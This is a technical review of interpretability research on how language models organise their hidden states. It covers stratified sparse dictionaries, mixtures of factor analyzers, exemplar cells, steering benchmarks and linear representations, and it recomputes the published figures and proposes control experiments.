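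Gregor and LeCun trained LISTA to approximate the best codes for a fixed dictionary. Li and Sarwate learn their dictionaries too, so LISTA has no fixed set of correct codes to match, and a poor code could reflect a badly trained encoder rather than the shape of the data. Synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) show that the encoder can matter, since recomputing each code by optimisation brought the coefficients closer to the true ones even with the dictionary held fixed.

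### Five groups of texts in three models

Li and Sarwate took 500 texts from each of six datasets, 3,000 in all. Three datasets contain film reviews, which are long in IMDB, single sentences in Rotten Tomatoes, and short sentences and phrases in SST-2. The others contain Amazon product reviews, tweets, and AG News articles. The text vectors came from the last layer of each model, but the paper does not explain how a text's hidden states became one vector.

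The seven experts had 32 atoms each, and their sparsity levels were 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Training ran for 100 passes through the data. The researchers set the number of strata to five in advance, "for easier analysis". For each stratum, they reported the PCA dimension at the 75% threshold and the average sparsity level, weighted by the gate.

They give these figures for RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019, and for two larger models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The last is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

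| Stratum | RoBERTa: PCA dimension | RoBERTa: active atoms | Llama: PCA dimension | Llama: active atoms | DeepSeek: PCA dimension | DeepSeek: active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20.68 | 2 | 18.44 | 4 | 20.96 |
| 1 | 11 | 20.20 | 16 | 18.55 | 9 | 16.96 |
| 2 | 10 | 19.72 | 4 | 11.70 | 3 | 21.28 |
| 3 | 13 | 20.50 | 16 | 19.15 | 12 | 20.35 |
| 4 | 5 | 19.51 | 13 | 17.11 | 8 | 22.87 |

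Li and Sarwate interpret the varying dimensions and sparsity levels as a sign of stratification. In their three-dimensional plots, texts from similar datasets cluster together and tend to share a stratum. This pattern is clearer in the two larger models, whose gates also concentrate weight on fewer experts. They suggest that these models may have smoother embedding spaces, and that RoBERTa's gate spreads weight over all seven experts because its space is less smooth.

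If a concentrated gate counts as evidence of well-separated strata, and an even gate counts as evidence of a rough space that needs every expert, it is hard to imagine a negative result. Yet we would also expect an even gate if there were no regions for the experts to specialise in.

### Does the gate match sparsity to dimension?

If the experts had found strata of different dimensions, the higher-dimensional strata should use more atoms. Li and Sarwate do not check this. The calculations below are not theirs but use only their published figures and settings.

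A gate that gave all seven experts equal weight would have an average sparsity level of 20. RoBERTa's strata range from 19.5 to 20.7. Moving 3% of the total weight from the 8-atom expert to the 32-atom expert would raise the average from 20 to 20.7. The values are therefore consistent with a gate that assigns nearly the same weights in every stratum.

An average of 20 could also be consistent with strong specialisation, if half the texts in a stratum used only the 8-atom expert and half used only the 32-atom expert. The entropy of the gate's weights would reveal such specialisation, since it is $\log 7 \approx 1.95$ for a text that uses all seven experts equally and zero for a text that uses one. The abstract mentions statistics on gating entropy and on distances between experts, but the paper gives no values for either.

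Llama's stratum 2 shows the clearest specialisation. Its average of 11.7 active atoms requires at least 69% of the weight to go to the experts that use 8, 12 or 16. This stratum also has a low PCA dimension, 4, as the hypothesis predicts. But stratum 0 has an even lower dimension, 2, and averages 18.4 active atoms.

The order of the strata gives mixed results:

- In RoBERTa, the order by dimension is identical to the order by active atoms. Two random orders of five items would match only once in 120 times, so the agreement may be real even though the differences in active atoms are tiny.
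- In Llama, two strata have the same dimension. Of the nine pairs with different dimensions, seven have the same order on both measures.
- In DeepSeek, seven of the ten pairs are reversed. The stratum with the lowest dimension, 3, uses 21.3 atoms on average, and a stratum of dimension 9 uses the fewest, 17.0.

In total, 20 of 29 pairs agree, compared with about half expected by chance. This is a weak tendency based on only three models.

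Little in the method would train the gate to choose sparser experts. With suitable atoms, any of the seven experts, even the one that uses all 32 atoms, can reconstruct vectors in a three-dimensional subspace with zero error. Training would favor the sparser experts only if the loss penalized active atoms, and Li and Sarwate describe no such penalty and give no formula for their training loss. Five of the fifteen strata have a PCA dimension below 8, so even the sparsest expert uses more atoms than these strata have dimensions.

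An expert with fewer active atoms can have a more complicated shape. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose 8 of 32 atoms, so the sparsest expert, which uses 8, can generate up to that many eight-dimensional subspaces, which together span up to 32 dimensions. The densest expert uses all 32 atoms, so it generates a single flat subspace, which is a smooth manifold. If its atoms are linearly independent, the sparsest expert is already a stratified space with more than 10 million pieces, so assigning a text to an expert does not assign it to one stratum.

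Blending the experts is also a problem, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero and so every expert contributes to every text. When the gate weights the experts evenly, a reconstruction can draw equally on all seven codes, which have $8 + 12 + \dots + 32 = 140$ active atoms out of 224. The model is therefore an additive mixture, which approaches a union only as the gate concentrates on a single expert.

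Experts can also reconstruct a vector jointly instead of specialising in different regions. For example, the equal-weight average of the outputs (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) is exactly (2, 1, 0), although neither output is close to it. If the training loss depends only on the blended output, it does not penalise this behaviour.

### Where the five groups come from

The gate gives each text seven weights, but Li and Sarwate report results for five strata and do not explain how they got from seven to five. They may have clustered the gate's weights or the text vectors.

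Clustering by gate weights would separate texts weighted toward sparse experts from texts weighted toward dense experts, so the groups would differ in average sparsity by construction. Clustering the text vectors has a different weakness, because an algorithm set to find five clusters will find five in any dataset, including a single smooth cloud.

Pieces of a smooth surface can have different PCA dimensions. Suppose points are spread evenly over a flat strip five units long and one unit wide, and the strip is cut into a rectangle four units long and a square. The rectangle's length accounts for 94% of its variance, so PCA gives it dimension one at the 75% threshold. The square has equal variance in both directions, so PCA gives it dimension two. The difference comes from the cut, since both pieces belong to the same flat surface.

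Elongated groups can also get a low PCA dimension even though they extend in every direction, like the earlier Gaussian cloud with variances 10, 1 and 1. Li and Sarwate note that language-model embeddings often vary much more in some directions than in others, so the low dimensions in their results could arise this way. A stratum with very few texts would also have a low dimension, whatever the shape of the space, because three points, for example, vary in at most two directions. Li and Sarwate do not report how many texts each stratum contains.

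Text length may also cause some of the differences, because it varies between the datasets along with the subject. If a text's vector is the average of its tokens' hidden states, averaging over more tokens removes more of the variation between tokens but leaves the variation between topics. For example, suppose topics vary along one direction with variance 1, and individual tokens vary independently along 20 other directions with variance 2 each. Averaging over 20 tokens reduces the variance in each of the 20 directions to 0.1, and the PCA dimension is 14. Averaging over 200 tokens reduces it to 0.01, and the PCA dimension is 1, even though the hidden states have the same distribution in both cases.

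If the text vector is instead the last token's hidden state, punctuation and formatting at the end of the text may matter more than its length. The datasets differ in these ways too. Rotten Tomatoes sentences, for example, are all in lower case, and IMDB reviews contain HTML line breaks.

The three sets of film reviews could help to separate the effect of subject from that of length. If subject matters most, long IMDB reviews should share strata with the short texts in SST-2, and if length matters most, they should be closer to long texts about other subjects. Counting how many texts from each dataset fell into each stratum would help to test this, but the paper has only plots. Finding Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 in the same stratum would be little evidence either way, because both come from the same collection of sentences.

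### Separate dictionaries or a shared one?

Two studies compare regional dictionaries with alternatives of the same size. They use hidden states and other vectors inside a model, not text vectors, but they show which comparisons matter.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) replaced one SAE with many, called experts, and trained a router to send each hidden state to one of them. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 and about 820 million tokens. For the same amount of computation, these Switch SAEs reconstructed hidden states better than one ordinary TopK SAE, because each expert could have as many atoms as the whole ordinary SAE. When the total was fixed at 24,576 atoms, divided among 16 to 128 experts, the Switch SAEs did slightly worse than the ordinary SAE.

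A slight loss at equal size is not evidence against regions, because a shared dictionary with the same atoms can produce every reconstruction the separate experts can, and can also combine atoms from different experts. With ideal codes, it can never do worse. The size of the loss is more informative because it shows how much those extra combinations help. Mudide and colleagues attribute the loss to atoms that several experts have to learn separately. Between 5% and 10% of the atoms in Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in the ordinary SAE. They argue that no division of the features into groups can be perfect, because features from different groups always occur together in some inputs. Hidden states in GPT-2 thus seem to have some regional structure, with some features shared between regions.

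The controls in *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) are closer to those needed for text vectors. The paper studies one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts language model whose own router selects 8 of the layer's 128 experts for each token. Bistras and Johnson gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 atoms and allowed up to four to be active per expert output. Each token therefore had 4,096 atoms available, of which at most 32 were active. Trained on ten million tokens, the dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs.

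Each control changed one aspect of this design and kept the limit of 32 active atoms:

- Eight large dictionaries, one for the router's first choice, one for its second and so on, had the same total number of atoms. They explained 48.1%.
- Eight small dictionaries, assigned in the same way, offered each token the same number of atoms to choose from. They explained 45.8%.
- A full set of 128 dictionaries, with the links between experts and dictionaries reshuffled for every sequence of text, explained 38.7%.

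The last control shows that having many separate dictionaries does not help if vectors are assigned to them arbitrarily. The dictionaries assigned by expert led the control with the same number of atoms by only 3.8 percentage points, even though the model's design gave each expert its own subspace. An expert's output lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions within the 2,816-dimensional space, so knowing the expert narrows down where the vector can be. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the lead comes from this. They tested one layer of one model, did not compare against a single dictionary for the combined output, and had used the evaluation texts during earlier development. If regions in text vectors are less distinct than Gemma's experts, the advantage of separate dictionaries may be even smaller.

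### An experiment that could fail

A fair test of Li and Sarwate's claim would use texts of matched length from several domains, a stated rule for turning each text into one vector, and a separate evaluation set. Each text would use only one expert, so that the model is a union rather than a sum. A small penalty for each active atom would steer the gate toward sparse experts for simple regions.

An easy first comparison of reconstruction error is between seven dictionaries of 32 atoms each and one shared dictionary of 224, with 16 atoms active for every text. Specifying the active atoms takes about 80 bits with the shared dictionary and about 32 with the separate ones, including the choice of dictionary. The separate dictionaries therefore allow only a tiny fraction of the shared dictionary's combinations, so if they reconstruct new texts almost as well, the regions capture real structure.

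| Comparison | What it checks | Expected result if the vectors lie in separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary of 224 atoms | Whether vectors mix atoms from different regions | Only slightly lower error than the seven dictionaries |
| One dictionary of 32 atoms | Whether one region would be enough | Clearly higher error |
| Seven dictionaries, with texts assigned at random | Whether the assignment of texts matters | Clearly higher error |
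| Artificial vectors from one Gaussian cloud with the real mean and covariance | Whether the method finds strata where there are none | Much smaller differences in dimension than in the real data |
| Artificial vectors that each add points from several subspaces | Whether the method mistakes sums for regions | A much larger advantage for the shared dictionary than in the real data |
| Artificial strata of known dimensions | Whether the method can find strata at all | The known groups and dimensions |

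The Gaussian comparison takes the least work because it requires no new texts, only random vectors that go through the same gate, the same division into five groups and the same PCA. If the five groups of Gaussian vectors had dimensions ranging from 2 to 16, as Llama's strata do, the published dimensions would be no evidence of strata. The vectors that add points from several subspaces could be generated from the additive mixture that Bhalla and colleagues define.

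Low error would not show that the dictionaries had found the right atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43%.

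Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real hidden states while keeping the atoms close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of how interpretable their atoms were, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The seven dictionaries could be checked in a similar way, by training a gate with random atoms in place of learned ones. Random atoms would reconstruct poorly, since 32 of them span under 2% of the dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B. But if the gate still produced the same five groups, the groups could not depend on what the dictionaries had learned.

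Passing all these tests would show that the embeddings form separate regions, each with its own subspaces. Calling the regions strata would also require evidence of how they meet and evidence that their dimensions remain stable as the threshold and neighbourhood size change.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the study or published a reply to it. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, cite it as identifying a stratified structure but do not test the finding. They also observe that mixture-of-experts models struggle to sort data by its geometry when they are not given the correct groups. Li and Sarwate's gate would have to do this sorting without them.

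Martinez and colleagues propose a method that estimates the number of strata and their dimensions from the data, so the number would not have to be fixed at five. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns which way to move a noisy point to bring it back towards the data. Very close to a smooth stratum, these movements are almost perpendicular to it, so the number of independent directions among them indicates the dimension of the embedding space minus that of the stratum. The researchers prove that the estimates become correct as the sample grows, assuming that strata cross at an angle and that the noise is equal everywhere. Averages over short texts are noisier than those over long ones, so this method would also need texts of matched length.

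## Do local Gaussian regions describe hidden states better than global directions?

Local regions work better than SAE atoms for steering a model, but nobody has shown that they describe hidden states better than global directions do. A global direction, such as an SAE atom, has one meaning throughout the space, while a local direction applies only within its region. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided hidden states into thousands of regions and beat SAEs on most of their tests. In their most closely matched comparison, though, one set of global directions did as well as the regions on three of four tasks.

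### A centre and a few directions

A **mixture of factor analyzers (MFA)** describes a set of vectors as many overlapping Gaussian clouds, each of which can stretch along its own few directions. In region $k$, a vector has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the $R$ columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and $z$ holds $R$ independent standard normal coordinates. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent in each coordinate, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix $\Psi$ that all regions share. The centre and the directions define an affine subspace of dimension $R$, which the noise thickens. If a share $\pi_k$ of the vectors comes from region $k$, the density is

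$$p(x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k),\qquad C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi.$$

Each vector comes from one region, so the model resembles a union rather than an additive mixture. It differs from K-subspaces in that the regions need not contain the origin and membership is a matter of probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ came from region $k$, and a second formula estimates its coordinates there:

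$$r_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)},\qquad \hat z_k=(I+W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

The reconstruction is $\sum_k r_k(x)(\mu_k+W_k\hat z_k)$. When one region has nearly all the probability, this is just a centre plus an offset.

In a two-dimensional example, two equally common regions each have one direction and a noise variance of 1 in both coordinates. Region A is centred at (2, 1) with direction (3, 0), so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B is centred at (8, 1) with direction (0, 3), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically.

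The point (6, 1) is 4 units from A's centre and only 2 from B's. But A's points spread much more widely along the horizontal axis than B's, so the density at (6, 1) is 0.0226 under A and 0.0068 under B. Bayes' rule therefore gives A a probability of 77%. K-means would assign the point to B because it uses only the distance to each centre.

Within A, the estimated coordinate is $3\times4/(1+9)=1.2$, which gives an offset of (3.6, 0) and a reconstruction of (5.6, 1). The offset is slightly shorter than the true difference of 4 because the model treats part of that difference as noise. B's best reconstruction is its centre, (8, 1). Averaging the two reconstructions, weighted by the probabilities of A and B, gives (6.16, 1).

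Only the subspace spanned by the columns of $W_k$ has a definite meaning. Rotating the columns within it leaves $C_k$ unchanged, so the data cannot determine the individual columns.

### Fitting 32,000 regions

*Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) gives the standard fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation. The algorithm alternates between computing the probabilities and coordinates above and refitting the regions to them, much as K-subspaces does. Shafran and colleagues instead used gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of the data, starting from centres that k-means found in 4 million hidden states. Completely random starting centres often led to poor solutions.

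They trained 12 MFAs, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Every region had ten directions, and they trained each MFA on 100 million hidden states from the Pile, a large public text collection. The largest MFAs had 352,000 vectors, counting centres and directions, compared with about 65,000 atoms in the SAEs for Gemma and 131,000 in those for Llama.

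Neither MFAs nor SAEs are clearly better at reconstruction. On 10 million hidden states from Wikipedia, the 32,000-region MFAs had lower reconstruction error than the SAEs at Gemma's layer 18 and Llama's layer 8, but higher error at the other two layers. The paper's text states that the SAEs did better at all four layers, which contradicts its table.

Replacing each hidden state with its nearest k-means centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of an MFA with the same number of regions and ten local directions in each. The local directions therefore remove only about a quarter to a third of the error that centres alone leave. This estimate is rough because the two methods place their centres differently, but it suggests that most of the variation within a region lies outside its ten directions, so the regions are not close to ten-dimensional.

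### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions are narrow and cover a single word in different contexts. In a region for the token "National", one direction promotes words like "League" and "Hockey" and another promotes "Committee" and "Congress". Other regions are broad, such as one for film and television genres, with directions for fantasy, sitcoms and detective stories.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions as broad or narrow, using 25 typical contexts for each region. Adding regions made more of them narrow in both Gemma and Llama. Gemma's became mostly narrow, but Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions, so a description of one model's regions may not apply to another's.

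The labels for individual directions are less reliable. GPT-5-mini labeled directions semantic if they tracked meaning and syntactic if they tracked form, such as punctuation or capital letters. The share of semantic directions rose with the number of regions. But human annotators agreed only weakly on these labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another training run could also produce different columns for the same subspace because of the rotation problem, and the labels might then change.

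Nearby regions often have related themes. GPT-5-mini compared the typical contexts of 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs with those of each region's three nearest neighbours. It found at least one neighbour with the same theme for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

These figures imply that 39% of all neighbours matched. If each neighbour matched independently at that rate, about 77% of regions would have at least one match and 6% would have three. Matches are therefore concentrated in some neighbourhoods, while many regions have none. The study did not include a comparison with randomly chosen regions, so it does not show how much of the matching is due to distance.

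Shafran and colleagues conclude that a curved concept may stretch over several regions, just as an SAE may spread such a concept over several atoms. For example, one set of regions covers different emotions. But an MFA would also use flat patches to cover a single smooth surface, so finding thousands of regions is not evidence against a single manifold.

### Two parts against many

Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of each decomposition people can interpret. They wrote 50 hidden states as sums of parts $v_i$ and computed the interpretability fraction

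$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert},$$

where $\mathcal I$ contains the parts labelled interpretable. MFA scored 0.96 on average and SAEs scored 0.29.

These scores are hard to compare because the methods split a hidden state into different numbers of parts. An MFA decomposition has two parts, the centre and the whole offset, while an SAE decomposition has one part for every active atom. If a centre has length 10 and its offset has length 3, a sensible label for the centre alone gives a score of 0.77. A method that left the hidden state whole and labelled it "a sentence about films" would score 1. The formula also does not account for reconstruction error.

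The labelling procedures differ too. For an MFA offset, graduate students judged whether the hidden state's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. For an SAE atom, a language model judged whether an existing one-line description fitted the context. An atom could therefore fail because its description was poor, whereas an offset needed no description in advance. Applying the neighbour test to complete SAE codes would be fairer. The scores show that MFA explains a hidden state more briefly, which is useful, but they do not show that its directions are three times as interpretable.

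### Swapping one fact for another

Localisation tests, which come from the benchmark *MIB* (2025), are stricter because they change the model's behaviour. In the simplest example, addition, the model must carry a one to compute 17 + 25. If we replace the features that supposedly represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

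Shafran and colleagues used four of the benchmark's tasks. Three are about a city's continent, language and country, and the fourth is about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
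| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The last two columns show supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which raw coordinates of the hidden state to swap, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. PCA, SAEs and MFA find their features without supervision, but all three then use a mask trained on the right answers to choose which features to use.

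MFA beat the SAEs on all eight rows, PCA on seven and DBM on five, but its lead over the SAEs may come from the training data. Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs on the benchmark's examples, with 25 or 50 regions for the city tasks and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. They also reported the best result from several sizes and ranks. The SAEs were public ones that their developers had trained for general use.

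A better control, which the paper reports only in an appendix, is a single factor analyzer with the same rank as the MFA but only one region. It matched MFA on the city tasks, so dividing the space into regions added nothing there. On multiple choice it reached only about 35% in both models, probably because it had too few directions (at most 50). Shafran and colleagues take this result as evidence that harder tasks need local regions, but PCA, which also uses global directions, scored 77.9% and 74.3%.

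Restricting the mask to MFA's centres gives similar results. In Gemma, accuracy on the city tasks barely changed, at 86%, 64% and 59%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. For a city's continent, either the region's position or a small global subspace is enough, and the test cannot show which description is right. In the multiple-choice task, the position of the correct answer depends on variation within regions.

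### Steering towards a centre

To steer with an MFA, Shafran and colleagues move a hidden state $x$ part of the way to a centre:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the point (6, 1) from the earlier example moves to (4, 1), halfway to A's centre. Steering with an SAE instead adds a multiple of an atom to the hidden state and leaves the rest unchanged.

They steered continuations of "I think that" with 250 centres or atoms per layer. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the target concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best of about 15 steering strengths. On Gemma, MFA roughly doubled the SAEs' median score. On Llama, it raised the median by about a third overall, but layer 8 was an exception. In most settings, MFA also beat difference-in-means, which takes the difference between average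 hidden states with and without a concept.

Prompting the model to discuss the concept still worked better than MFA, and so did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns a steering direction from labelled examples. MFA's continuations were somewhat less fluent than those from SAEs, with average ratings on Gemma of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 1.00. One likely reason is that moving the hidden state halfway to a centre also halves the part of it that represents the sentence so far.

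Both methods scored low. In a preliminary test of 100 MFA centres and 100 SAE atoms at Gemma's layer 18, the mean scores were 0.24 and 0.195 out of 2, respectively. Each method was also scored on expressing its own concepts rather than a common list. A theme such as film genres may be easier to express than the narrower property that an SAE atom picks out, though adding regions did not consistently change MFA's scores.

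The same preliminary test supports the idea that a centre is a location. When the researchers added multiples of the centres instead of moving towards them, MFA's mean score fell to 0.124.

In *MAxBench*, an independent benchmark, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) also found that location matters. They compared ten methods, including MFA, in four models on six concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved hidden states towards them, and checked whether the model wrote about varied members of the concept. Affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, and much of the advantage came from their offset from the origin rather than their directions. As in the MFA study, no method consistently beat prompting.

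### Why equal ranks leave dimension open

Shafran and colleagues gave every region in a given MFA the same rank for simplicity, so they could not test whether local dimension varies between regions. Li and Sarwate's dictionaries did at least allow different numbers of active atoms.

The trained MFAs, which are public, still hold some information about dimension. If the hidden states in a region varied in only three directions beyond the noise, training should shrink the other seven columns of $W_k$ towards zero, up to a rotation. Counting the directions that remain large would estimate each region's dimension. However, the count could not exceed ten, and the weak improvement over k-means suggests that many regions vary in more than ten directions.

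One solution is to estimate the ranks. According to *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019), Fokoué and Titterington did this in 2003 with a random search that adds and removes regions and directions. Such searches are slow and would be difficult to run on 100 million hidden states. It would be simpler to train MFAs of rank 5, 10, 20 and 40 and see at which rank each region stops improving on new text.

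### Cells around observed examples

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) divides hidden states into regions around stored examples, called exemplars, without using Gaussians or local directions. The method first subtracts a common centre from every hidden state and scales the result to length 1. It then goes through the hidden states in order. Each one joins the nearest exemplar if that lies within a threshold distance, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. Exemplars never move, and the process stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 hidden states, adds none. Each exemplar's region contains every point closer to it than to any other exemplar.

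Rumbelow subtracts the centre because hidden states share a large offset from the origin. This offset may also explain part of the affine subspaces' advantage in *MAxBench*, since moving a hidden state towards a subspace through the origin can take it away from where hidden states normally lie.

The cells depend on the order of the data. With a threshold of 1, the numbers 0, 0.8 and 1.5 give two exemplars in that order, 0 and 1.5. If 0.8 comes first, it is the only exemplar. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same text in five different orders and matched up their cells. Rumbelow also predicted how stable each cell would be, using only its number of members and how closely they agree. The average cosine similarity between matched cell means was about 0.8 for the fifth of cells predicted to be most stable and 0.6 for the fifth predicted to be least stable. A researcher can make these predictions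 after a single build and discard doubtful cells.

The number of cells depends heavily on the threshold, which Rumbelow sets as a percentile of the distances between pairs of hidden states. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the tenth percentile gave 203 cells, the fourth 1,193, the second 5,129 and the first 20,295. The count roughly quadrupled each time the percentile halved. If hidden states formed well-separated clusters of similar size, the count should level off over some range of thresholds, but it did not. The cells therefore look more like a grid laid over the data than a set of natural clusters, although clusters of many different sizes could also keep the count from leveling off.

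Cells are still useful for detecting concepts, and they need little data to build. On AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used labelled texts to choose one cell per concept and then tested it on new texts. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Exemplar partitioning scored 0.937, SAE atoms chosen in the same way scored 0.911, and two supervised methods that fit a direction to each concept scored 0.946. Building the cells took about 3.6 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the SAE's training data.

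This result is weak evidence for regions because the detector uses the mean of the chosen cell as a global direction. It measures the cosine similarity between that mean and each token's hidden state, without checking which cell the token falls into. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, so a detector can do well on this benchmark with little more than vocabulary recognition.

Another of Rumbelow's tests does use cell membership. A linear classifier predicted properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the fraction of its tokens in each cell. With 20,295 cells, it reached 90.5% of the accuracy of a classifier that used the average hidden state. With 203 cells, it reached 82% of that accuracy, with 78.6% of its predictions correct compared with 95.9% for the hidden-state classifier. If half the texts have each property, guessing is correct 50% of the time, so the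 203-cell classifier achieves only about 62% of the hidden-state classifier's improvement over guessing.

### When features combine

Cells become inefficient when a hidden state carries several features at once. Suppose it encodes a colour, a language and a grammatical role, with ten possible values each. Sums of 30 directions, one per value, can represent every combination, but giving each combination its own cell takes 1,000 cells. Rumbelow saw a small version of this with prompts such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse threshold gave three cells, one for each final colour. A finer one gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours, but neither gave a cell for the bracketed colour alone.

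MFA handles this better because language and grammatical role can vary along the local directions of a colour's region. But it has to learn a separate copy of those directions for each colour's region. Comparing the copies would directly test whether the structure is local or global, and Shafran and colleagues report a hint that the copies are not really different. Adding a region's local direction often promoted its theme even when the hidden state came from outside the region, as a global direction would.

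They offer this only as a qualitative observation, but their public MFAs could be used to check it systematically, by comparing the principal angles between the ten-dimensional subspaces of different regions with those between random subspaces. If the same directions recurred across regions, a shared dictionary would describe them more compactly, whereas finding that most regions had their own directions would be evidence for local geometry.

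## What have flat subspaces shown about how models organise concepts?

Researchers have found directions for hundreds of concepts, and intervening on some of these directions changes what a model writes. These results support linear structure for many individual concepts, but they don't establish the shape of the whole space.

The claim in a subspace analysis is that one can read a concept from a few linear directions, or change it by moving hidden states along them. The evidence may come from variance, a probe or an intervention, and these can conflict. Suppose a tiny network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is $x$.

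- PCA finds that the direction (1, 0, 1) explains all the variance.
- A probe that looks only at the first entry recovers $x$ perfectly.
- Changing the first entry has no effect on the output, because the network ignores it. Changing the third entry does.

Measuring variance shows where the hidden states spread out, and probing shows what information they contain. Only intervening on them shows what the rest of the network responds to, though the results can still be misleading.

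### Directions between words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connect directions, probes and interventions mathematically. They start from the model's last step, which gives the next token $y$ after text $x$ the probability

$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\right).$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$. Some models, including Llama 2, have a separate table of output vectors, while Gemma reuses its token embeddings as output vectors.

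The concept male ⇒ female has a linear representation if the difference $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ points in the same direction as $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$ and all similar differences. That direction, $\bar\gamma$, is automatically a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, a positive multiple of $\lambda^\top\bar\gamma$. An ordinary probe might also pick up correlated concepts, for example if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men.

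Changing a concept without affecting others requires a different vector. Two concepts are **causally separable** if they can vary freely, as sex and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not separable, because a word can't switch to both languages at once.

Suppose the output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The direction for male ⇒ female is (1, 0), and the direction for English ⇒ French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the scores of both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king", so it also makes French more likely.

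The angle of 45° between the two directions has no significance for the model. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every final hidden state by $A^{-\top}$, changes the angles but leaves all the probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore look for a **causal inner product**, under which separable concepts are perpendicular. They use

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma',$$

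where the covariance is over the vocabulary. This choice assumes that, for a randomly chosen word, knowing its language reveals little about its sex. Even with this assumption, a family of inner products remains possible, and they have no principled reason for picking this member.

For the four words, the inverse covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and the causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0. Multiplying (1, 0) by this matrix gives the steering vector (4, −4). Adding that to the hidden state raises "queen" and "reine" by 4 and leaves "king" and "roi" unchanged, so the balance between languages stays the same.

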